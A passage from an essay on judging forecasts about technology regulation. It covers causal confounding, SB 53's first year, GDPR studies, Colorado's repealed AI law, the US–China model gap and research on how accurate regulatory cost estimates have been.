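In this example, the law has no effect on investment, but it tends to pass after accidents, which scare investors. The chance that investment will fall is 50% after an accident and 12.5% without one, whether or not the law passes. An investor who says "if this law passes, there is a 38% chance that investment will fall" is right. But she would be wrong to conclude that the law raises the risk from 14% to 38%, because the difference comes from the accidents.

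To find the effect, we ask what would happen if someone imposed the law whether or not there had been an accident. The risk would then be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.2, or 20%. If someone blocked the law in every case, the same sum would also give 20%. Statisticians write the investor's figure as P(fall | law) and the figure for an imposed law as P(fall | do(law)), where "do" means someone intervened.

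Prediction markets don't remove the difficulty. In a conditional market, traders buy a contract that pays $1 if the law passes and investment falls, and is refunded if the law fails. In the example, well-informed traders would pay about 38 cents for this contract and about 14 cents for the matching one that is refunded if the law passes. A legislator who read the 24-cent gap as the law's effect would vote against a harmless bill.

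The economist Robin Hanson has proposed governing by such markets, a system he calls futarchy. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* illustrates the objection with vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels have lower death rates, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. The price in a market on whether a random person will die should therefore be lower if that person has high vitamin D, even if every trader thinks the vitamin does nothing. An earlier essay, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, used an imaginary American election to show how a society that followed such prices could make the wrong choice.

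One remedy is for legislators to draw lots to decide whether to pass the law. An accident then couldn't influence the decision, and the difference between the two prices would measure the law's effect. No legislature is likely to do this with a major bill. A legislature could instead promise to draw lots for one bill in a thousand and let the market pay out only on that one, but few traders would tie up their money for so small a chance of a payout. Running separate markets for years with and without an accident is another option, but it solves the problem only for causes somebody thought of in advance.

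Forecasts about real AI laws are open to the same mistake. A legislature that passes a strict AI law may also raise taxes or tighten labour rules. An executive may correctly predict that companies will leave if the AI bill passes, even though the bill caused none of the departures.

### SB 53's first year

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so the effects people predicted have had nearly a year to appear. The law required the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans, which also had to cover the risks of models used only inside the company. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, these developers could black out trade secrets and security details. Every frontier developer, large or small, also had to publish a report before releasing a new frontier model. The report had to describe the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarise the developer's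 assessment of catastrophic risks and explain the role of outside evaluators.

Other duties are less visible to the public. Developers must regularly send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. They must also provide channels for whistleblowers, who can sue if the company retaliates. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that injures at least 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState (2025). McGuireWoods (2025) noted that only the attorney general can enforce the penalties.

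Outsiders can't yet see much beyond the published plans and reports. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the Office of Emergency Services must begin issuing annual anonymised incident reports by 1 January 2027, and the attorney general's summaries of whistleblower reports are due from the same date. Until then, a year with few publicly known incidents could mean that few occurred, that companies failed to report them, or that the state received many reports that it has not yet described.

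In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) reviewed how California should put SB 53 into practice a year after it passed. They see the law largely as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and they think the state still has to get better at checking what companies disclose. Officials have yet to make important choices, including how detailed the safety plans should be and how to sort through incident reports. Forecasts made in 2025 that SB 53 would be burdensome or useless were therefore partly forecasts of those choices.

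SB 53 did not cause all of the published plans. Anthropic and OpenAI both had safety frameworks in 2023, long before California required them, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect five months before SB 53's. To measure what SB 53 added, someone would have to compare the 2026 documents with what the companies would have published without the law.

None of the four big Californian developers appears to have moved its headquarters since the law took effect. This counts against predictions that any AI safety law would cause a quick exodus. It is weak evidence of what would have happened under SB 1047, which would have imposed much heavier duties. The companies also had little to gain by moving, since New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

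Nobody seems to have published data on what complying with California's law cost, how long the law delayed releases, whether it led any start-up to choose another state, or whether it prevented any harm. Researchers could try comparing developers just above the $500 million revenue threshold, who have more duties, with developers just below it. But so few companies train frontier models that one firm's bad year could distort the result. Researchers also have little time, because isolating the effect of California's law will be much harder once the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027.

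### Apps and investment after Europe's privacy law

Researchers have much more data on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It gave people rights over their personal data and allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. Opponents of AI regulation can cite it as a technology law that did measurable damage, although it isn't an AI law.

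*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports the most dramatic numbers. It tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. The number available reached 2.8 million at the end of 2017, then fell by almost a million, or about 32%, by the end of 2018. The rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2%. The paper concluded that the GDPR had driven out a third of existing apps and halved the arrival of new ones.

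Janßen and colleagues also tried to estimate what the missing apps would have been worth. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, a law that raised their costs would mostly deter the failures, and users would lose little. If success were pure luck, halving the number of new apps would halve the number of hits. The number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the number of new apps overall, which suggests that success was mostly luck. They used a model of how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, and estimated that the slower arrival of new apps would eventually reduce the benefit users get from the app market by 32%. The estimate did not include any benefit from better privacy.

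It is hard to show that the GDPR caused the fall. The law applied to any company in the world that handled the data of people in the EU, so there was no clear group of unaffected apps for comparison. The study relied heavily on timing.

A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) gave a rival explanation. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to support recent versions of Android, and in 2018 it carried out its first major purge of outdated and poor-quality apps. Daily counts show that the Play Store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect, and another half a million by the end of April. Numbers then held steady for a few weeks before a further 750,000 apps disappeared between 19 May and October. Nearly half of the year's fall therefore came before the law applied. Quarterly data obscure this sequence because April and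 late May are in the same quarter.

The Oxford researchers also pointed to Apple, which had always removed outdated apps. Its store lost about a tenth of its apps after the GDPR, about the same share as before. Europe accounted for less than 18% of Google Play's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law had made a third of the world's apps unviable.

Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policy changes and concluded that they came too early or too late to explain the exits. University of Oxford researchers argued that this overlooked the purge, and their argument is convincing on exits. The GDPR probably caused some of the exits, but nobody can say how many without Google's removal records.

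The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to something other than the law. Arrivals also fell by about half in Apple's store, and Google's purge can't have caused that. But a worldwide cause, such as a maturing app market, would have affected both stores. Arrivals began falling in 2017, and the researchers argued that developers were anticipating the law. But by the researchers' own measures, developers' interest in the GDPR rose only slightly before jumping in the quarter it took effect. If few developers were thinking about the law in 2017, something else may have started the decline.

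Their survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers suggest that the law had a real effect, but they don't show how large it was, because the survey left out developers who had quit the business and respondents may have blamed the law for apps that were failing anyway.

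Studies of venture investment have a better comparison group. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman used difference-in-differences to compare technology deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. In an early version of their work, they estimated that the number of weekly EU deals fell by 17.6% relative to US deals, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. In a follow-up study, they found larger effects when the main investor and the start-up were in different countries or unions.

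Comparing Europe with America overstates Europe's loss if investors moved money from one to the other. Suppose each would have attracted $100 million and the law shifts $5 million from Europe to America. Europe gets $95 million and America gets $105 million, so the comparison shows a gap of $10 million although Europe lost only $5 million. American investment might also have sped up in 2018 for reasons unrelated to the law. The estimates also cover only the short run, and investors who held back in 2018 because they were unsure how regulators would apply the law could have returned later.

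The GDPR evidence therefore supports a modest form of the industry's prediction, that a broad technology law can reduce launches and investment. It doesn't support applying the one-third figure to an AI law such as SB 53, because the GDPR covered millions of small developers and SB 53 applies to a handful of companies that train frontier models.

### Who left Colorado, and why

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed one of America's first broad AI laws in May 2024. It required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems, for example in hiring or healthcare, to take reasonable care against discrimination. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June. Before that date, they repealed it and replaced it with a narrower law, which Polis signed on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower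 Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). No company ever had to comply with the original law, so any businesses it drove out left because they expected to have to comply.

In April 2026 the Colorado Chamber of Commerce published a tally of 98 companies that since 2019 had moved operations out of the state, expanded in other states instead, or decided against coming to Colorado. The chamber blamed an increasingly burdensome regulatory climate in *New Report Tracks Colorado Company Relocations, Lost Opportunities to Other States* (2026). The yearly count fell from 14 in 2019 to 6 in 2022, then rose to 27 in 2025, according to Steamboat Pilot & Today's *Nearly 100 Colorado businesses have left or scaled back operations since 2019* (2026).

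The rise after 2022 fits the prediction, but the tally covers every industry and the chamber doesn't claim that the AI law caused the moves. Companies also mentioned taxes, the cost of living and the supply of skilled workers. Texas attracted the most, with 21, and California came second with 10. A company leaving to avoid AI regulation would be unlikely to choose California, so at least some of these companies probably moved for other reasons.

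The tally also includes only losses. Polis replied that "far more" companies were coming than leaving, as PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026) reported. The chamber's one figure for both gains and losses is that Colorado had gained 36 headquarters of publicly traded companies and lost 70 since 2022. That is better evidence that the state had a problem, but it doesn't show that the AI law was the cause. Business leaders were also complaining about sick leave mandates, pay transparency rules and environmental reviews.

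Palantir's departure attracted the most attention. The data analysis company, the state's largest public company by market value, announced on 17 February 2026 that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami. Rutledge quoted the company's annual report in *Colorado Regulatory Climate Draws Scrutiny After Palantir Relocates Headquarters to Florida* and wrote that Palantir "made no bones about what prompted the move".

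The passage in the annual report is part of a long list of risks, which American companies have to disclose to investors. Palantir mentioned Colorado's law alongside the EU's AI Act and laws in California, Utah and Texas, and warned that complying with such laws could be "difficult, onerous, and costly". The passage doesn't mention relocating. Moving to Miami also wouldn't free the company from European law, or from Colorado's if it kept doing business there.

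Palantir had other possible reasons to leave. CBS News' *Palantir, controversial data company tied to ICE, CIA, multiple countries' militaries* (2026) reported that protesters had gathered outside its Denver offices over its work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and that its announcement gave no reason for the move. A labour organiser who had campaigned against the company told CBS News that no single thing had driven it away, and named the protests, the AI law and Florida's weaker labour laws. The Real Deal's *Palantir moves HQ to Miami from Denver, boosting Magic City's AI industry* (2026) reported that the company was leaving "ahead of" the AI regulations and "following" protests, which correctly gives the order of events without stating a cause. The AI law may well have contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

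Even the size of the loss is uncertain. Polis said about 500 people worked at Palantir's Denver office. The Common Sense Institute, a Colorado research group, put the number at 87 and projected a total loss of 724 jobs, including those at suppliers and other affected businesses, according to Denver7's *Departure of Colorado's largest public company Palantir could mean economic pain*. A company can move its official address without moving many of its staff, and Palantir's new headquarters was, at least at first, a co-working space 17 miles north of downtown Miami, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026).

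The institute had also forecast that Colorado could lose 30,000 technology jobs if the AI law took effect as first written. Brianna Titone, a legislator who sponsored the law, called the threats to leave "a scare tactic". The repeal means that nobody can test either claim. Legislators faced pressure from xAI's lawsuit as well as from business warnings. President Trump had also named Colorado's law in an executive order against state AI rules, as Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* noted.

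The replacement drops the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments. Companies that use AI in important decisions about people must still disclose it and keep records, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. But LawFuel reported in June that a court order pausing enforcement also covered the new law, until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block it.

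State officials published draft rules in October and promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months' notice and complained that the state had produced no quantitative analysis of what the rules would cost. The complaint is reasonable, because without an estimate made before January, neither officials nor businesses will have a forecast to compare with the actual costs.

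### The lead over China

People who predict that regulation will give China the lead in AI are predicting something measurable. In early December 2026, the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, which are American. Sebastian Raschka calculated this from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The gap varies by skill. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

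A gap of three months leaves little room for error, so the worry is serious. But American AI laws can't explain much of how China came so close. The Chinese company DeepSeek startled investors with its R1 model in January 2025, a year before SB 53 took effect. Congress has passed no frontier AI law, and the state laws now in force mostly require disclosure. Chinese companies face regulation too. China has been regulating AI since 2021, according to *Is the EU AI Act actually useful*, an article in the investor's newsletter Air Street Press.

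Chinese companies can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reported in November 2026, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that an American official considered distillation the main reason the gap was narrowing, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The clearest case of the American government holding back a leading model came in June 2026, when export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable for a little under three weeks. During that time, the best model available to the public was weaker than it would otherwise have been. But Anthropic still had Fable and could keep working on its successor, so the withdrawal didn't set American research back by three weeks.

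The size of a future law's effect depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. If safety testing held back every American model by two weeks, the public gap would shrink from about thirteen weeks to eleven and stay there. If a law made American research 5% slower and left Chinese research unaffected, China would gain 0.6 months every year, and a three-month lead would disappear in five years. The second case assumes Chinese developers don't depend on American progress. If they rely on distillation, slower American releases would slow them down too.

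If a licensing law held each new model back for six months, the best model an American business could buy would, at the current gap, be about three months behind the best Chinese one. The prediction about China is therefore plausible for a law like that but not for one like SB 53. The American laboratories would still have their newer models in-house, so a forecaster would have to say whether "the lead" means the best model anyone has built or the best one the public can use.

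## How past industry forecasts about regulation turned out

AI laws are too new to show how accurate the AI industry's forecasts usually are. But other industries have warned lawmakers about regulation for decades, and many of those warnings are old enough to check. When Congress debated amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1989 and 1990, the main industry lobbying group predicted "quiet death for businesses across the country". Ford testified that "we just do not have the technology to comply" with new exhaust limits, but carmakers began making cars that met them in 1993. A trade group said that supermarket refrigerators would shut down if the country rushed to stop making CFCs, the coolants that damage the ozone layer. The refrigerators kept running after production ended in December 1995, six months before the date under discussion.

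These examples come from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Industry Claims about the Costs of the Clean Air Act* (2009). The committee published them while the House was considering a climate bill, and it chose warnings that had not come true.

Nobody appears to have counted how many of the industries that predicted regulation would ruin them were actually ruined. That base rate would help readers judge a prediction that a law will ruin the AI industry. A fair count would need a list of predictions that someone compiled before knowing how they turned out, but the committee compiled its list afterwards. Economists have studied the narrower question of how the estimated cost of a rule compares with what people later spent on it.

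### Twenty-five rules

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared regulators' forecasts of what rules would cost with estimates made afterwards, usually by independent researchers. They consulted more than 50 experts and found only 25 rules with both estimates. Eighteen came from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The economists counted a forecast as accurate if the later estimate was within 25% of it.

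Regulators overestimated the total cost of 12 rules, underestimated it for 2 and got it about right for 5. The evidence on the other 6 was too thin to judge. (The paper's abstract gives six underestimates, but in its results table that is the number for cost per unit.) Harrington and colleagues' 2000 journal version covers 28 rules, with 14 overestimates and 3 underestimates.

The results are different for cost per unit, such as the cost of removing one ton of a pollutant. Regulators overestimated it for 12 of the 25 rules and underestimated it for six. State and foreign regulators made half of the overestimates, though they were responsible for only seven of the rules. EPA and OSHA together made six overestimates and six underestimates.

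Total cost is the cost per unit multiplied by the number of units, and the federal agencies often got the number of units wrong because they overestimated how much pollution rules would remove. For example, OSHA's consultant predicted that three steel companies would spend about $91 million to protect workers from coke oven fumes, but a later survey found that they had spent $5 million to $7 million. A major reason was that the companies hadn't fully complied. Incomplete compliance makes a rule cost less than forecast, but it also means the rule protects fewer people.

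Sometimes rules did cost less than forecast because people found cheaper ways to comply. In the 1970s, officials setting a limit on a toxic chemical in cattle expected farmers to have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers changed their practices and destroyed only three. Harrington and colleagues found several such cases. Forecasts were especially likely to be too high for rules that used prices or tradable permits and left companies to choose their own methods, and regulators overestimated the costs of seven of the eight rules of this kind.

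Some overestimates came from the way agencies work. An agency often softens a rule after estimating its cost and doesn't always revise the estimate. It may deliberately publish the highest plausible figure, because a low one could embarrass it or weaken the rule in court. Agencies also correct underestimates more often than overestimates, because companies complain when an estimate is much too low, but hardly anyone complains when it's too high.

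Agencies get most of their cost data from the companies they regulate, so a company's mistake can end up in an official estimate. The mistake may be honest. A company has little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way to meet a rule that may never pass, so it quotes the price of equipment already on sale. Its warning about the cost may also delay the rule, giving engineers time to find something cheaper. Harrington and colleagues suspected that some rules, if they had taken effect at once, would have cost nearly as much as companies said.

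### The price of acid rain

The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act created a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, the gas from coal-fired power stations that was causing much of America's acid rain. Each permit covered one ton. According to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, electric utilities predicted a permit price of $1,000 to $1,500 and EPA predicted $750, but the price stayed below $250 until 2003. *The Cost of Reducing SO2 (It's Higher Than You Think)*, in Public Utilities Fortnightly, reported that Carol Browner, who ran EPA, cited the $1,500 forecast in 1997 and pointed out that permits were selling for less than $100.

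Browner compared a forecast with the price of a permit, which is a poor measure of what the law cost. The price shows roughly what a utility would pay to remove one more ton after buying its expensive equipment. Smith, Platt and Ellerman (1998), in *The cost of reducing utility SO2 emissions*, called such comparisons "apples-to-oranges". They put the average cost, including equipment, at about $200 a ton, which they said was within the range forecasters had first projected.

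The Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade group, helped fund that paper. But Harrington and colleagues, whose funding came partly from EPA, reached a similar conclusion about the programme's first phase. In 1990 the consultancy ICF forecast that this phase would cost $450 million to $860 million a year, and two later studies estimated the annual cost at $726 million and $832 million.

The utilities' own forecast of the total cost was much less accurate. An Edison Electric Institute study suggested that the law would cost customers $5.5 billion a year at first and $7.1 billion a year by 2000, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Government Regulation*. In 2003 the White House budget office put the actual cost at $1.1 billion to $1.8 billion a year. The forecast was about three to six times that amount, though the utilities might fairly object that Congress was still considering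 several bills when they made the forecast.

They were also wrong partly because moving coal by rail became cheaper. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) explains that Congress freed railways in 1976 and 1980 to set their own prices. The cost of carrying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to Midwestern power stations then fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Some utilities would have switched to this coal without any acid rain law. About a third of the early cuts in emissions came from the railway reforms, so fewer of the cuts had to come from the law than forecasters had assumed.

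### Vinyl chloride and catalytic converters

In 1974 OSHA proposed to limit factory workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make PVC plastic, to one part per million. The president of Firestone's plastics division said the limit put the industry on "a collision course with economic disaster". OSHA's consultant argued that factories couldn't meet it and estimated that even much looser limits would cost $109 million a year.

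OSHA imposed the strict limit anyway. Within a year, a new process that removed much more of the gas from the plastic was on the market. Researchers at the Wharton School later estimated that the industry was spending about $20 million a year to comply. PVC prices rose by about 6%.

In the vinyl chloride case, the forecast cost was $109 million and the actual cost was $20 million. The error was larger than the difference between the two figures, because the actual limit was stricter than the one in the forecast. But the forecast came from the government's consultant, not someone in the industry. The Firestone executive gave no number, and "economic disaster" is no easier to score than the "death knell" that Li predicted for academic AI.

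Catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust, are a weaker example. The Pew Charitable Trusts contrasted the car industry's estimate of $860 per vehicle with a figure of $288 from the National Academy of Sciences. The academy published its figure in 1972, before carmakers had to fit converters, so it was also a forecast. The comparison therefore doesn't show which estimate was right.

California's rules for low-emission cars, which Harrington and colleagues included, provide a better test of carmakers' forecasts. In 1994 the industry estimated that the technology would add $788 to the price of a car, and the state's air regulator estimated $114. A 1998 survey found that the actual cost was $83. The industry's forecast was more than nine times that amount, while the regulator's was about a third too high. Part of the industry's error may be due to accounting, because its consultants treated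 indirect costs differently from the regulator. The regulator also carried out the 1998 survey, so it was assessing the accuracy of its own estimate.

### Who was forecasting, and who chose the cases

Harrington and colleagues scored regulators' forecasts and left out companies' because they expected companies' forecasts to be biased. So their count of 12 in 25 is not a base rate for industry forecasts, though people sometimes quote it as one.

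Few studies have checked the accuracy of companies' forecasts. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011) summarises most of them. In 1980 a consulting firm found that industry had overestimated the capital cost of four out of five pollution rules, and that EPA had overestimated three. A 2002 study of 17 rules on fuels and vehicles found that EPA's predictions of price rises were usually too high but more accurate than the industry's. A Stockholm Environment Institute study found that the cost figures companies gave in negotiations were consistently too high. These studies all suggest that companies tend to overestimate the costs of regulation, but the samples are small.

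In the most quoted count, *Falling Prices* (1997), Hodges examined 12 rules and found that all 12 cost forecasts were too high, 11 of them more than double the outcome. That year he and the economist Eban Goodstein retold the cases in The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, to argue that limiting carbon emissions would be cheaper than people feared. They said they had included every case they could find. But some of the forecasts came from government consultants rather than industry, and some of the "outcomes" were later forecasts. In 1988, for instance, EPA estimated that halving CFC production would cost $3.55 per kilogram. The "outcome" was a 1993 estimate of $2.45 for ending production altogether, made more than two years before the phase-out was due to finish.

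Goodstein and Hodges also reported a poor industry forecast about jobs. In 1990 the economist Robert Hahn, working for a business lobby, estimated that controls on toxic air pollution would eliminate at least 20,000 jobs, mostly at coke ovens. Congress passed stricter controls than he had assumed and set up a fund to retrain workers who lost their jobs. In almost seven years, fewer than 7,000 workers used it. Most were coal miners laid off because of the acid rain rules, and none came from closed coke plants. Some people may have lost jobs without applying for help, but Hahn had called his figure a "rock-bottom estimate".

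The two authors also reported that forecasters had badly underestimated the cost of cleaning up existing pollution, which is evidence against a general rule that forecasts are too high. In 1972 EPA expected proper sewage treatment to require $12.6 billion, but the country had spent more than $160 billion by 1981. Harrington and colleagues suggested that this happens because the agency and its contractors both want a government-funded project to go ahead, so neither gains by publicising a high cost. A company facing a new rule usually wants to stop it, so it benefits from a high estimate.

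### How a fair forecaster can usually be too high

If one forecast is twice the actual cost and another is half of it, the ratios of forecast to actual cost are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. That average suggests that forecasters overestimate costs by 25%, even though one forecast was too high by a factor of two and the other was too low by the same factor. The average is skewed upward because underestimates can only produce ratios between 0 and 1, while the ratio for an overestimate has no upper limit.

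Simpson, an economist at EPA, showed that the ratio of estimated to actual cost averages more than 1 even when the forecaster is unbiased. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, the best estimate is the average, $100 million. That estimate will be either twice the actual cost or two-thirds of it, and the average of those two ratios is 1.33.

Counting overestimates can mislead too. If ten rules are each forecast to cost $100 million, and nine cost $70 million while the tenth costs $370 million, the total is $1 billion, exactly as forecast, even though nine of the ten forecasts were too high. Simpson gave reasons to expect real costs to follow this pattern. One is that analysts often multiply the cost per factory by the number of factories, and occasionally both turn out to be large. In his simplest example, the product of two random numbers between 0 and 1 falls below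 its average about 59% of the time.

He proposed a different test, using a straight line:

actual cost = *a* + *b* × forecast cost + error

If forecasters have no bias, *a* should be 0 and *b* should be 1. Simpson found only 18 rules with usable total-cost figures, eight of them Dutch and one from EPA. His estimates were −0.092 for *a* and 0.948 for *b*, both close enough to the unbiased values that chance could explain the differences.

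With so few rules, the test could easily miss a moderate bias. The margin of error for *b* runs from about 0.8 to 1.1, and at 0.8 actual costs would be a fifth below the forecasts. In the published version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), Simpson cautioned that finding no bias in limited and noisy data is not a strong argument that there is none. He was more confident that the forecasts were inaccurate. They ranged from about a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times as much.

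Morgenstern's *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (2018) reviewed nine newer case studies containing 34 comparisons of forecasts with outcomes. Only 12 of the comparisons concerned costs, which regulators had overestimated in 10 cases and underestimated in 2. The other 22 concerned benefits, with 10 overestimates, 6 underestimates and 6 accurate forecasts. Morgenstern, who also co-wrote the 25-rule study, concluded that regulators tended slightly to overestimate both costs and benefits.

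"Slight" is a fair word even though 10 of the 12 estimates were too high, because five of the 10 are for household appliances in a single study and four are for the same water-treatment programme in four states. If each programme counts once, regulators overestimated the costs of three and underestimated those of two. One of the two underestimates was for the second phase of the acid rain programme, a programme that people often cite as evidence that forecasts are too high. Nearly a quarter of the generating units studied weren't complying in the cheapest way, so the programme cost more than a model of a perfect market had predicted.

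The other underestimate was for a rule requiring fuel companies to use more biofuel. In 2013 and 2014, the price of the credits that companies used to comply rose to as much as 1,400% above EPA's cost estimate, although speculators may have caused part of the rise. EPA had not allowed for delays in developing advanced biofuels. Assuming that an industry will invent cheaper ways to comply can therefore produce forecasting errors as large as assuming the opposite.

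### The drugs that companies did not launch

All these studies measure spending. The best-known study of the inventions a rule prevented is about medicines, and its findings are much more favourable to opponents of regulation.

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it. They already had to show that it was safe. Companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and only about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. In a 1973 evaluation, the economist Sam Peltzman used data from before 1962 to model how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market. The model predicted that without the law companies would have kept introducing new drugs at about the old rate, so he attributed the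 whole fall to the law. He estimated that the harm to patients, after subtracting what they saved by not buying useless drugs, was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their spending on medicines.

Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. Companies may have run out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide would have made them more cautious whatever the law required. The number also fell in other countries. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require the same proof that a drug worked. The number of new drugs per dollar of research had dropped in both countries, but more in the United States. This suggests that the American law caused part of the fall, but less than Peltzman claimed.

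Another objection is that a count of new drugs gives a slightly altered antihistamine the same weight as the first antibiotic. If the law mostly stopped companies from launching drugs that didn't work, a fall in the count was what Congress wanted. Peltzman had looked for this and found little evidence that useless drugs had become a smaller share of the new ones. His critics had the better argument about the size of the law's effect, but the comparison with Britain makes it hard to believe that it had none.

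Peltzman measured the effect of a law, not the accuracy of anyone's forecast, so his study doesn't show that drug companies predict well. But a study of compliance costs would have counted the cost of the extra clinical trials and left out the drugs that companies never developed.

### Which past cases resemble AI laws

The choice of past cases matters at least as much here as it did for the baker, who could triple her base rate by counting only the towns without a car park. A lobbyist for an AI company would like lawmakers to think of the drug law, while a campaigner for regulation would prefer acid rain. It is fairer to choose cases by what each law makes companies do, before looking at how the forecasts turned out.

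The pollution and workplace rules are a reasonable comparison for estimating the cost of the plans and reports that SB 53 requires, though few of those rules were mainly about disclosure. Developers can choose how to do much of this work, they will probably get faster with practice, and they have the same reasons to overestimate the cost as carmakers had.

Most of the alarming forecasts about AI laws concern effects other than the cost of this work. LeCun warned that start-ups would die, and Brooks expected developers to stop releasing open models. Harrington and colleagues noted that regulators' cost estimates omit "discouraged investment" and "retarded innovation", and they omitted both from their own comparison because they had no data. Evidence that companies exaggerate the price of a filter doesn't show that they exaggerate the number of inventions a law will prevent. *Three Myths about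 Federal Regulation* calls it a misperception that the costs of regulation are mainly clerical.

Drug approval is the closer match for a law that makes developers get a licence before they release a model. Both make a company wait for an official's permission, and officials get more blame for approving something dangerous than for delaying something useful. Like drug approval, the GDPR probably kept some products off the market, in its case new apps, and nuclear regulation may have done the same.

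The drug law's effect could understate or overstate that of an AI licence. A six-month wait would use up more of a leading AI model's useful life than of a drug's, because the model may have rivals within months, while a drug patent lasts for years. But drug trials take years, while the federal order of June 2026 provides for at most 30 days of early government access. The drug law is a good reason to take forecasts of lost inventions seriously when a law requires a licence, but a single case can't supply a base rate, and economists disagreed about how large its effect was.

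SB 1047's safety plans and audits resemble the pollution rules, but the threat of a lawsuit over a released model could have discouraged developers much as an approval process does. Someone estimating the bill's effects would have needed the pollution cases for the cost of the paperwork and the approval cases for the models that companies might not have released.

None of these groups includes rules that lawmakers abandoned, such as Colorado's first AI law. If lawmakers tend to drop rules when industry's warnings about them are sound, the rules that survive will make industry's forecasts look less reliable than they are.

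### Adjusting an estimate

Suppose a trade group says that a new law on safety testing will cost AI developers $200 million a year. A legislator who wants to correct this figure can start with the 19 rules for which Harrington and colleagues could judge the total cost, but she also has to assume how large the errors are. She assumes that an overestimated rule costs a quarter of the forecast, because the vinyl chloride industry spent about a fifth of what OSHA's consultant had forecast for looser limits, and utilities spent between a sixth and a third of what they had predicted for controlling acid rain. For an underestimated rule, she guesses three times the forecast.

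| How the forecast turns out | Rules out of 19 | Assumed cost | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 12 | $50 million | $32 million |
| About right | 5 | $200 million | $53 million |
| Too low | 2 | $600 million | $63 million |
| All | 19 | | $147 million |

The law will most likely cost $50 million, a quarter of the trade group's $200 million forecast. But the average across the 14 cases is $147 million, only about a quarter less than the forecast, because the two expensive cases contribute more to it than the 12 cheap ones. A legislator should therefore expect the forecast to be much too high, but should use the average when weighing the law's costs against its benefits.

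The average depends heavily on her guess about the expensive cases. If those rules cost one and a half times the forecast instead of three times, it falls to $116 million. The 19 forecasts also came from regulators, and companies probably overestimate more often. If 16 of the 19 were too high, 2 about right and 1 too low by a factor of three, the average would be about $95 million. She could therefore defend discounting a company's estimate of its compliance costs by between a quarter and a half, but not dividing it by nine on the basis of the California car figures.

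If the trade group also says the law will stop its members from releasing two models a year, she shouldn't apply the same discount to that number. She should instead ask which models the group means, whether the law requires permission to release them, and what happened to similar models in places that already have such a law.

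## The prediction that regulation destroys a capability

If a law blocks two AI model releases a year, developers can release those models once legislators repeal it. The damage lasts much longer if developers forget how to build such models in the meantime. A lost capability is something a society could once do but would now have to relearn.

People often confuse a lost capability with milder harms such as delay, higher prices and relocation. If a town closes its high street, the baker might open a month late, raise her prices because she has to wheel her flour in by hand, or move to the next town. The town loses a capability only if she retires without training anyone and her successor follows her recipes but still bakes flat loaves. Reopening the street would soon end a delay, but the successor still wouldn't know how to bake.

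### How people forget

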